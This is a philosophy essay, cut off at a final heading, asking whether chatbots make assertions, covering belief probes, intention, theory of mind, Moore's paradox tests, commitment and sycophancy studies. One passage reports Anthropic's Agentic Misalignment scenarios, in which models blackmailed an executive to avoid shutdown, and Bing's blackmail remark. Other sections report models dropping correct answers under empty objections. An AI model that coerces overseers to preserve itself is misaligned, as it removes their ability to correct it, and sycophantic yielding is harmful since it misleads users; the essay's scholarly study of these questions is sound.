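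Fine-tuning for correctness makes little difference to this dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe fine-tuning as further text prediction in which people sometimes decide which continuation is correct. That description fits LaMDA better than Sparrow, which had no existing text to match during reinforcement learning. But even before fine-tuning, a model distinguishes the senses of "bat", follows English grammar and gets its words from English speakers. Fine-tuning may also give its internal states functions that involve the world, but anyone who thinks meaning requires an intention to communicate won't accept a function as a substitute.

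### Belief and the decision to speak

The pupil with the worksheet may believe the sentence he reads out, but he would read whatever was on the page. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes a remark that the philosopher Bernard Williams made in 1973, which ties the concept of assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". The remark suggests this argument:

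1. Only something that can decide whether to say what it believes can make assertions.
2. A language model has no beliefs. (Most open to doubt)
3. A language model does not decide what to say.
4. So a language model cannot make assertions.

Combined with the first premise, either the second or the third would be enough. Much of the evidence about belief comes from probes, which are simple programs trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave language models short true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated the true statements from the false ones, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along this direction, the models became more likely to treat false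 statements as true, or true ones as false. So the models were using this information, rather than just containing a pattern that an outside observer could detect.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting a model's internal states as beliefs. The states should be accurate, be consistent with one another, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. A probe that works for cities but fails for chemistry, or that gives a high score to both a statement and its negation, would not meet these standards.

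In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues used a model's internal activity to rank possible answers to factual questions. This often identified the right answer more reliably than the model's outputs did. In some cases this ranking put the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

States that carry information about truth are not necessarily beliefs, since a thermometer's internal state carries information about the temperature. But the states in these experiments cover many subjects and influence what the model writes, which makes the comparison with belief more reasonable. The fact that models predict text is therefore not enough to show that they lack beliefs.

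Fine-tuning for correctness doesn't seem to create these states, because Marks and Tegmark found them in models that had only been pre-trained. But fine-tuning can change how closely a model's outputs follow them. For example, after Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants were trained for customer satisfaction, their claims depended less on what the models rated probable. Training that rewards true answers should have the opposite effect.

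A mismatch between what a chatbot's internal states indicate and what it writes still doesn't amount to deciding what to say, because it could be a fault. If a thermometer's display freezes while its sensor keeps working, the display no longer matches the sensor, but the thermometer hasn't decided to mislead anyone. To meet Williams's condition, the chatbot would have to control whether its words match its beliefs.

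In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that language models can't do this because they can't act at all:

1. Performing a speech act is a way of acting, and acting requires intentions.
2. Only an autonomous organism can have intentions. (Most open to doubt)
3. A language model is a mechanism that serves purposes set from outside.
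4. So a language model cannot perform speech acts.

On this Kantian view, an organism maintains and organises itself, whereas a machine does what somebody built it to do. The words "For Now" in the title leave room for later systems that are more like organisms.

Fine-tuning for correctness won't satisfy Gubelmann, since the developers chose that standard too. But it is unclear why the origin of a purpose should matter so much. Children get many of their aims from their parents, and nobody chooses the desires that come from evolution. It seems more important whether a system now pursues an aim, for instance by trying another method when the first fails. Some chatbots do this when they search for a fact, find nothing and search again with different words.

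Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have suggested requiring an objective instead of an intention, partly because some kinds of intention may require consciousness. But what developers call a model's training objective isn't automatically an objective of the model itself. A dog trained with biscuits, for example, may want only the biscuits and not share its trainer's objective of obedience.

Almotahari thinks that arguments from the concept of assertion can settle at most a dispute about words. Someone could grant that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, call its outputs "quasi-assertions", and claim that people learn from them the same way they learn from assertions. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller make a similar point about airport announcements, which inform passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes them. A critic of chatbot assertion would then have to show that something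 important is missing when a computer makes the announcement.

### Whether a chatbot can think about other minds

A speaker who wants to inform somebody usually has some idea of what that person believes. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that language models can't have any such idea. He doesn't deny that they might have intentions of other kinds. He attributes a broader denial of intentions to Butlin and Viebahn, but their argument about sanctions does not depend on one. His own argument has these steps:

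1. A system that learns only from statistical patterns, with no causal assumptions built in, cannot learn what causes what.
2. Language models learn only from such patterns.
3. Understanding beliefs and intentions means having a theory of what causes them and what they cause.
4. So language models do not understand beliefs or intentions.
5. To assert something is to intend to cause a belief in a hearer by means of her recognising that intention. (Most open to doubt)
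6. So language models cannot make assertions.

The claim about statistical patterns comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records don't think that the prayers caused the rain. In Murcia, a long dry spell makes rain more likely afterwards, and it also makes people pray. In Pearl's notation, "do(prayer)" means that somebody intervenes to make the church pray, whatever the weather has been like. The researchers' explanation implies that

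P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

The record of prayers and rain would look the same if prayers really caused rain, so nobody could discover the right explanation from that record alone. Tiehen thinks a language model is always in this position. It can learn that "crying" often occurs near "pain", but not that pain makes people cry. If a church used a chatbot to answer requests for prayers, the chatbot might produce "Please God, make it rain" whenever somebody mentioned a drought. On Tiehen's view, it wouldn't be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond to them.

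Fine-tuning could make a difference here, because Pearl's point is about systems that only observe, whereas in reinforcement learning the rewards depend on what the system does. Suppose that experts on a forum write confidently and are usually right. A model that learns to predict their posts will associate confident wording with correct answers, much as the records associate prayer with rain. If developers then reward it only for correct answers, it can give the same answer in confident and hesitant wording and receive the same reward for both. The training is in effect an experiment showing that confident wording doesn't make an answer correct.

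The premise that models learn only by observing patterns seems false of Sparrow, though it fits LaMDA's imitation of crowdworkers fairly well. But training for correctness may teach a model little about minds, because the reward ideally depends on the facts and not on what anyone thinks of them. Training for approval could teach it more. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one, the model receives information about how its wording affects people. It could learn from this without a concept of belief, just as a dog can learn that whining makes its owner open the door without thinking about what the owner believes.

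Language models also do well on many tests of whether they understand other minds. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look for it in the original folder. Winnie Street and colleagues asked models and people about chains of mental states, such as what one person believes another wants a third to imagine. On the longest chains, GPT-4 answered correctly 93 per cent of the time and people 82 per cent.

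Tiehen replies that models can pass these tests in a different way from people. A child can't see beliefs and pains and has to infer them from behaviour, but the words "belief" and "pain" appear directly in text. A model can learn how these words are associated with other words without having a theory of the states they refer to.

Tiehen adds a test based on behaviour. A system that understood minds could use that understanding to get what it wanted from people, so we would expect it to lie, plead and make threats. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it did nothing further and had no clear purpose. Tiehen finds the evidence of such behaviour underwhelming, although he accepts that experiments on whether models deceive their developers are relevant.

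The evidence is stronger than he suggests. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes simulated office scenarios in which models from several developers learned that an executive planned to shut them down. Many threatened to reveal his affair unless he called off the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and a model might have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Still, unlike in the Bing case, the threats had a clear purpose and used something the executive would want kept secret.

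The premise about what asserting involves is more doubtful than anything in the dispute about causes. Tiehen says that he doesn't argue for it and that his conclusion might not follow on other accounts of assertion. For example, some philosophers think that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and a speaker could perhaps express a belief without having the concept of belief. Three-year-olds are also a problem for the premise, because they often fail tests like the one with Alice's photo but tell people things all the time.

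### What models make of Moore's paradox

We can also ask whether models understand what asserting something requires of a speaker. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although both halves of the sentence could be true. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. If that is right, the absurdity should disappear when the speaker isn't asserting anything.

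Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models with sentences of this kind, including versions of Qwen and Gemma and one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5. They selected 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates generated by a language model, and gave each one three endings: a Moorean one ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). They told the models that a person called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank such sentences.

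When the researchers reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, the models generally accepted them no more often than before, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. The researchers also tried the original wording in a different situation, where a teacher asks each pupil to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says, "The side gate is closed," and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

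The table shows how much the reading situation changed the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points. The last row is a control in which the first half of Robin's sentence doesn't come from the worksheet.

| Robin's sentence | Models reasoning before they answer | Models answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

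If the classroom setting had simply made any strange remark seem acceptable, the figures in the last row would be much higher. Most of the models responded to the difference between reading a sentence aloud and asserting it, as illustrated by the pupil and the teacher in the Canberra example.

Zheng and colleagues then examined whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. The models rated how likely Robin was to say various things, including the Moorean sentence, in each of 12 hypothetical situations. In a separate task, they rated how likely each situation was, given only what she said. If a model's ratings imply that Robin would never say the Moorean sentence in a certain situation, it should rule that situation out when told that she said it.

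As speakers, most of the models followed the rule that one should assert only what one believes. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Nearly all the models answered that she might say it was unsafe, and most answered that she wouldn't say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when many of the same models were given that second statement, they answered that this situation could explain it.

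The researchers measured this mismatch as a share of the situations that a model had ruled out as a speaker. For example, if a model had ruled out eight situations but accepted two of them as a listener, the rate would be 25 per cent. Across model families, the rates ranged from 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning and from 27 to 58 per cent with it. Many of the models also mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about certain sentences rather than working out what a speaker would do.

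Some of the mismatches may be less irrational than they look, because the comparison counts each situation only as possible or impossible. Suppose that Robin would say the Moorean sentence half the time when reading aloud but only once in 100 times in the skywalk situation. A model might count the second case as impossible for a speaker. But if the skywalk situation were 20 times as common, a listener who considered only these two explanations should give it a probability of

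(20 × 0.01) / (20 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

It would also help to know how consistent people are when they do both tasks.

The worksheet results count against the view that models react only to the form of a sentence. The mismatches give some support to Tiehen's suggestion that models handle talk about beliefs without reasoning about a believer. But even perfect scores wouldn't show that the models themselves assert anything, because every question was about what Robin would say or mean, and a model could know the rules of assertion without making assertions. The experiment also can't show whether fine-tuning for correctness matters, since the researchers did not compare the models with versions that were only pre-trained. Connecting the experiment with Bernard Williams's remark would require testing whether a model's own claims follow the rule it applies to Robin.

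### Whether a chatbot respects the people it answers

Almotahari's answer to the airport example is that a computer can't inform people in the way that a good human speaker does. Such a speaker takes the hearer's purpose in the conversation into account when deciding what to say, and acts accordingly. He calls this disposition discursive respect. His argument, slightly condensed, is:

1. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that ideal assertions do.
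2. This requires discursive respect for one's hearer.
3. If a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect in return. (Most open to doubt)
4. We owe a chatbot no such respect.
5. So a chatbot has no discursive respect for us and cannot make assertions.

The claim that respect creates a debt is based on Paul Grice's view of conversation as a cooperative activity, in which each person relies on the other to contribute. Suppose I ask a lost-looking stranger whether he needs help, and when he starts to explain, I say that I was just curious and walk off. I have treated him badly, because I didn't do my part in a conversation he was cooperating in. But if I close a browser tab while a chatbot is still writing its answer, I don't owe it an apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot wasn't showing me respect.

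Another possible explanation of why I owe the chatbot nothing is that I can't hurt it. Almotahari suggests that we owe respect to things we can harm by withholding it, for example by making them feel small, and that present chatbots aren't vulnerable in this way. If so, I would owe a chatbot nothing even if it considered my purposes as carefully as any person does. My lack of obligation would be evidence that it can't suffer, not that it lacks the disposition to take my purposes into account.

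Almotahari anticipates this reply and says that creating an obligation is part of what makes discursive respect the attitude it is, so a similar disposition that created no obligation would be something else. But the attitude was supposed to explain how speakers pass on knowledge. The speaker helps the hearer by trying to get things right for her, and it is hard to see how the speaker's capacity for hurt feelings adds to that.

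Fine-tuning for correctness weakens one of his supporting arguments. To show that models don't care about getting things right, he quotes a description of their training as producing plausible text whether or not it is correct. That description fits pre-training, but Sparrow's developers also trained it to give answers that were relevant to people's questions and supported by evidence, which is at least part of what a cooperative speaker tries to do. Fine-tuning doesn't affect the argument about what we owe a chatbot, because rewarding a chatbot for true answers doesn't make it any more vulnerable to harm.

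Almotahari also uses his conclusion to question whether models understand English. He follows Michael Dummett, who compared truth with winning at chess. Someone who could recognise a winning position but didn't know that players try to reach one would not fully understand winning. Likewise, someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows that speakers should aim to assert only true ones. Almotahari thinks that a model without discursive respect can't know how to use the concept of truth in this way. But a model that developers have penalised for false answers tends to avoid them, which would seem to count in its favour by Dummett's test. The model fails the test only if it must also avoid falsehoods out of respect for the hearer.

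His conclusion also applies only to "assertion" in a technical sense, as a way of passing on knowledge between cooperative speakers. He accepts that very young children make assertions only in the ordinary sense, so a chatbot could fail his test and still assert things as a small child does.

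## Whether a chatbot stands by what it says

Commitment accounts explain assertion in terms of the responsibilities a speaker takes on by making a claim, rather than her understanding, beliefs or intentions when she makes it. If a teacher tells her class that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a pupil asks how she knows, she can show him an atlas or admit that she isn't sure after all, but she can't reasonably reply that the question has nothing to do with her.

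### What an asserter owes

Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, sets out a general form of Robert Brandom's account. To assert something is to say it in a way that has two consequences, which last until the speaker retracts the claim:

- The speaker has to respond to appropriate challenges. She can give grounds for thinking that the claim is true, show that the challenge fails, or retract.
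- Hearers may normally rely on her authority. If the pupil repeats the claim to his brother, who doubts it, he can answer that his teacher said so. This passes the job of justifying the claim back to her.

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili holds that commitment includes both this duty to respond and the liability to blame that C. S. Peirce emphasised. On Marsili's definition, a speaker asserts something if and only if she utters words with that content, thereby presents it as true, and thereby commits herself to it.

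A speaker can take on one of these two parts of commitment without the other. A student in a debating contest has to defend his side's claims but cannot be blamed if they are false. A man who maliciously "guesses" that two absent colleagues are having an affair can be blamed if the claim is false, although he is allowed to answer "How do you know?" by saying that he was only guessing. The logician Charles Hamblin added a duty not to contradict oneself. Marsili accepts this duty but leaves it out of his definition, because anyone who has taken on the other two parts of commitment already has it.

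Brandom and Marsili disagree about what counts as a challenge. Brandom requires a conflicting assertion, such as "No, it's Sydney," from someone with an equal initial claim to be right. Marsili also counts "Is that true?" as a challenge, unless the conversation has already settled the matter.

On all these accounts, as Shapiro explains, commitment is a status that a speaker has under the norms of a social practice, not a mental state or a behavioural tendency. A witness who signs a statement remains committed to it even after refusing to discuss it, and an actor can improvise a spirited defence of his character's claims without being committed to them.

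### How far behaviour can support the claim of commitment

Chatbots often behave as if they were committed to what they say. A chatbot asked why it answered "Canberra" may mention that Parliament sits there. If a user shows it a newer population figure, it will usually withdraw the old one. Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots are impressively able to defend and explain their claims, avoid blatant contradictions and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. They treat this as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, but they don't infer from it that chatbots are asserters.

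It is hard to say what would make such behaviour a commitment. One answer is that the speaker must take on the commitment knowingly and intentionally. Marsili allows for this condition but does not require it. If the condition is necessary, the dispute over commitment depends on the earlier disputes about understanding and intention.

Another answer is that a commitment exists whenever the norms of a practice apply to the speaker. But treating something as obliged doesn't always make it so. A customer who tells a vending machine that it owes him a drink has not given it a duty. A duty to answer challenges seems to make sense only for something that can respond to them on their merits. Behaviour is therefore relevant, though not sufficient, and an obvious test is whether a chatbot abandons a true claim when somebody objects without giving a reason.

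### Experiments with an empty objection

Early chatbots did badly on this test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models changed 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that widely used AI assistants were sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with users even when the users were wrong. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they traced this partly to human preference judgements that reward agreement.

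A count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between giving way and correcting a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the two separately. He gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. After each answer, the user's line was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a reply of limited length, and Lee then read its final choice from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. These are some of the results:

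| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |
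| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

The two changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be chance. In general, if a is the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of right answers dropped and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak.

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. The objection helps only if a is below c/(c + k), so it is more likely to worsen the results of a model that is usually right.

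Lee's script objected to every answer, right or wrong, so the objection gave no information about whether the answer was right. The models with long replies apparently gained because they worked through the question again, much as a responsible speaker does when asked whether she is sure. But in the long-reply results above, they still dropped between about an eighth and a fifth of their right answers. Uncertainty doesn't explain all of these cases, because Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9.

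*Not One Belief* reports a less favourable result. Empty challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Short replies could explain this, since they nearly produced such a pattern in some of Lee's models, but the experiments may also differ in other ways.

Larger models vary widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 controlled replays. Each replay contained a question, an earlier answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. A matching replay left out the user's line, so the researchers could subtract the changes that happen when a model answers twice without it.

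Some of the lines asserted the opposite answer, while others only disputed the model's answer. This is close to the difference between Brandom's narrow notion of a challenge and Marsili's broader one. The table below covers questions about whether an action in a short story was morally wrong. It shows how much each kind of line raised the share of changed verdicts, in percentage points.

| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the verdict |
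|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how easily one kind of line moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily the other kind did (average correlation −0.01). Neither of the two lines in the table moved Claude Opus 5. So whether a model seems to stand by its claims depends partly on what counts as a challenge.

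Huang and Zhang did not assume that the moral questions had correct answers, so a changed verdict on one was not necessarily a mistake. They also used arithmetic problems, which do have correct answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, whereas another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Only the first model's behaviour resembles answering a challenge.

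The researchers also tested whether giving reasons made a model keep its verdict. When they put the model's own rationale before the verdict, the fairly confident opinion changed about 3 percentage points fewer verdicts than when the verdict stood alone. Filler of the same length, with claims of careful deliberation but no argument, produced much of the same reduction. If the argument itself had made the model keep its verdict, as it should when a speaker defends a claim, the filler would have helped much less.

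### How fine-tuning teaches correction and agreement

Fine-tuning for correctness can teach a model to change its answer for good reasons. LaMDA learned to replace Rafael Nadal's age in a draft when a search gave a different one. No user had seen the draft, so this was not yet a retraction, but the same skill is useful when a user supplies the evidence.

Fine-tuning can also teach a chatbot to agree with its users, as one would expect when approval is rewarded. *Not One Belief* cites work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy increased with training on human feedback. It also cites a later study in which tuning models to follow instructions increased sycophancy, but further fine-tuning on simple artificial examples reduced it. Fine-tuning therefore does not inevitably produce sycophancy.

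Even a reward for truth alone could teach a model to give way. Suppose a model's answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and users object to 10 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Once a user has objected, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28.

If there are only two possible answers, the model should switch, even though the user has given no reason. But if users object to right and wrong answers equally often, the chance that its answer is right stays at 70 per cent, and the model should keep its answer. A model that learned from knowledgeable users might therefore give way too easily to other users, even if it hasn't learned to please anyone.

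Developers can't solve the problem just by making models less likely to change their answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported-yielding", in which a model abandons a right answer when the user offers nothing new, from "rational-updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, suppressing unsupported-yielding can impair rational-updating. Lee found a related trade-off when he altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity. When answers were read off before the model could reason, one alteration cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

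### A true statement that the chatbot takes back

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. It answers that the capital is Canberra, where Parliament sits. The user replies that this doesn't sound right and asks whether the chatbot is sure. The chatbot apologises and says the capital is Sydney.

Under commitment accounts, the chatbot's readiness to retract "Canberra" doesn't show that it never asserted it. Retracting is one of the permitted responses to a challenge, and a timid witness who withdraws a true statement at the first sign of a lawyer's doubt has still made the statement. John MacFarlane imagines the opposite case, a speaker who admits that she can't answer good objections yet continues to stand by her claim. Shapiro thinks a defender of Brandom's account can say that she has made an assertion and is failing in the duty that came with it. If refusing to retract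 doesn't cancel an assertion, excessive readiness to retract presumably doesn't either.

The chatbot's worst failure is answering "Sydney" after it retracts "Canberra". This is a new claim that it has a duty to defend, and its only grounds are that the user doubted the old one. It also leaves its remark about Parliament unexplained. On Brandom's view, the user had not even made a challenge, so the chatbot did not have to withdraw "Canberra".

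A commitment theorist should therefore say that "Canberra" was an assertion if the chatbot was capable of commitment, and that the exchange alone can't show whether it had that capability. As Shapiro notes, though, speakers who make claims lightly and retract them whenever anyone objects may lose their authority, so that "the chatbot said so" is no longer a good answer to a doubtful brother. A habit of giving way also weakens the argument from behaviour, because a chatbot that backs down whenever someone objects isn't responding to the merits of the objection.

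### Why an apology adds little

Chatbots often apologize when they correct themselves, which seems to show that they accept responsibility. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that these apologies are at most rote, like a bank's recorded apology for a delay. They contrast such apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which the wrongdoer, among other things, accepts blame, regrets the harm and commits to not repeating it.

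In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given him earlier had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, then asked what the topic had been. It apologised without any information about what it had said or whether it had been wrong. LaMDA went further and apologised for insulting the hair of a classmate who did not exist.

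Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack the first-person attitudes and the moral agency that real apologies need. Even if a chatbot does better after apologising, this would not show that the apology expressed a decision to change. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, with or without good reason, as a person would only do to placate the user.

The argument is convincing about apology, but retraction requires less. A newspaper can correct a false report without expressing sorrow, and readers will know that it no longer stands by the report. So a chatbot's apology could be rote even if the accompanying retraction were genuine. Magnus and colleagues likewise say that their conclusion would hold even if chatbots could make assertions.

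Indiscriminate apologies make it harder to tell whether a chatbot has retracted anything. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 opened 80 per cent of its long replies to MMLU challenges with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it dropped only about 20 per cent of its right answers. A user who read only the opening words would often have wrongly thought that the model had withdrawn its answer. Magnus and colleagues suggest that future chatbots might apologise only when they have made a mistake and signal credibly that they will avoid similar ones. Such apologies would be more informative, even if they still expressed no remorse.

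### Which entity would hold the commitment

Copilot could not look up the conversation about the lost $130. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, although some versions can draw on earlier ones. On Brandom's account, a commitment lasts until the speaker retracts it, which raises the question of whether a chatbot that keeps no record of its claims can be committed to them.

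Forgetting alone does not seem to stop a speaker from being committed to what she said. A witness who signs a statement and later loses her memory is still committed to it. Marsili makes a similar distinction for anonymous speakers. A prank caller whom nobody can trace is safe from criticism in practice, but people would be entitled to criticise him if they found out who he was. The witness and the caller are each a particular person who could be shown a record of what they said, but with a chatbot it isn't clear who or what should be shown the record.

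One candidate for the speaker is the model itself. It outlasts any single conversation but takes part in a huge number at once. If it were asked for Australia's capital in a million conversations and answered "Canberra" in 99 per cent of them and "Sydney" in the rest, it would be committed to both answers. For Brandom, a commitment to one claim removes a speaker's entitlement to claims that conflict with it, so the model would be entitled to neither. A person who notices such a contradiction can withdraw one of the claims, but the model can't use one conversation to withdraw what it said in 10,000 others.

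The running conversation avoids this problem. It contains the claim, the challenge and the reply, and a contradiction within it is an obvious fault. Huang and Zhang's experiments also suggest that a model's consistency depends on the text of the conversation, whoever wrote it. They inserted verdicts that a model seldom gave and presented them as its own earlier answers. With no pressure from the user, the model switched to a different verdict only about half as often as it would have if answering afresh. A person has no duty to defend a letter forged over their signature, but the model tended to keep to the inserted verdict.

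Replaying a conversation creates another difficulty because it can continue in many ways. If the chatbot retracts "Canberra" in one continuation and defends it in another, it has both withdrawn and maintained the same statement. If each continuation has its own commitment, then a claim that the user read once belongs to several speakers. Users create the same situation on a small scale when they ask a chatbot to regenerate a reply.

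The third candidate is the character the chatbot presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name and a steady manner. A character can persist across conversations, even when developers replace the model. Characters in plays also make and retract claims, but Brandom remarks that what an actor says on stage licenses inferences only for the other characters, not for the audience. A user who asks about Canberra wants to know about the real city. If the assistant's commitment exists only within a fiction, it doesn't entitle the user to repeat the answer to his brother.

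The conversation seems the best candidate for the duty to respond, since a challenge to the remark about Parliament has to reach something that contains that remark. But it is a poor candidate for authority, because when the user tells his brother "the chatbot said so", he relies on the chatbot's record in many other conversations, which belongs to the model or the whole product. The teacher fills both roles, since she answers the pupil's question and has the reputation he relies on when he quotes her. A theory on which chatbots undertake commitments would have to connect the two roles or explain why a single speaker need not fill both.

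## Whether a chatbot can be sanctioned for false statements

The teacher's pupils rely on her reputation when they quote her, and they can also damage it. If they stop trusting her, she has to prove claims they would once have accepted on her word. Butlin and Viebahn think that something can make assertions only if its hearers can sanction it in a similar way.

### Three conditions

Butlin and Viebahn's argument starts from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Peter Pagin compares it to chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. Similarly, a speaker can assert something only if the norm of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance. Philosophers disagree about what puts the norm in force for a particular speaker. Some say that she must understand it, and others that she must intentionally commit herself to it. Either requirement would bring back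 the disputes about understanding and intention. Butlin and Viebahn say instead that the people she deals with must be able to sanction her for breaking it.

Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker can be sanctioned for false statements only if hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* asks anyone who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. Hearers have good reason to want this, because a speaker with something to lose has an incentive to check her facts. Hearers who can't check the facts themselves can count on her having that incentive.

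Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the condition about hearers. A user can notice that a chatbot is good on recipes and bad on football scores, and researchers can test it on thousands of questions, which people don't do with teachers. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call the resulting attitude "quasi-trust". It differs from mere reliance because people think the machine ought to be right and also predict that it will be.

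Fine-tuning matters for the sensitivity condition because training on human feedback lets people's assessments of a model's credibility shape its later answers. Butlin and Viebahn therefore think some chatbots may meet this condition. LaMDA used predicted ratings to choose between its replies, a little like a speaker who considers how people will react to a remark before she makes it.

This is a generous reading of "sensitive", though. Sparrow's raters did not keep a record of its mistakes and trust it less later, so approval of individual replies shaped Sparrow more than its standing with anybody did. On a stricter reading, a chatbot would be sensitive only if it responded to information about its standing, for example by searching more carefully after a user points out that it has been wrong twice.

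Some models can probably adjust their behaviour to a penalty, but they could do so without the penalty harming them. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four models abstained more often when the question stated a higher penalty for errors. The penalty was only a loss of points, and nothing suggests that this was bad for the models.

That leaves the condition about harm, which Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail. A chatbot's false statement can harm people. In February 2023, a promotional video for Bard, the chatbot Google had built on LaMDA, included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. This harmed the shareholders, but it is hard to see how it harmed LaMDA.

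### The thermometer with a feedback button

To defend the condition about harm, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people can press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Suppose it hangs in a greenhouse and reads 15 degrees when the temperature is 25. After the gardeners press the button ten times, it recalibrates and reads correctly from then on.

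The gardeners keep track of the thermometer's accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, so it meets the conditions about hearers and sensitivity. But the thermometer doesn't seem to have asserted that the greenhouse was at 15 degrees, and the gardeners don't seem to have sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that this is because losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer.

The greenhouse example is a good objection to the view that a chatbot can be sanctioned simply because feedback changes it. Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button beside each reply, and if the developers use the results in later training, the button works much like the one in the greenhouse.

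The thermometer example is weaker support for the claim that a lack of interests is what keeps a thermometer from asserting, because the thermometer lacks so much else. Williams and Bayne agree that it asserts nothing, but they point out that it can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between stating things and doing other things with words, and has no real understanding of what it displays. They think that if it had these abilities, it would be less obvious that it wasn't at least partway to asserting.

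Suppose instead that the thermometer stays as simple as before, except that it feels pain whenever its credibility falls. It now meets all three conditions, and its readings still have a descriptive function, but few people would say that it makes assertions. This is consistent with Butlin and Viebahn's view, since they claim only that their conditions are necessary. It does mean that the original thermometer would fail to assert even if losing credibility were bad for it, so its failure is weak evidence for the condition about harm. A better test would be a speaker who has everything else that assertion might require but would not be harmed by losing credibility.

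### What could be bad for a chatbot

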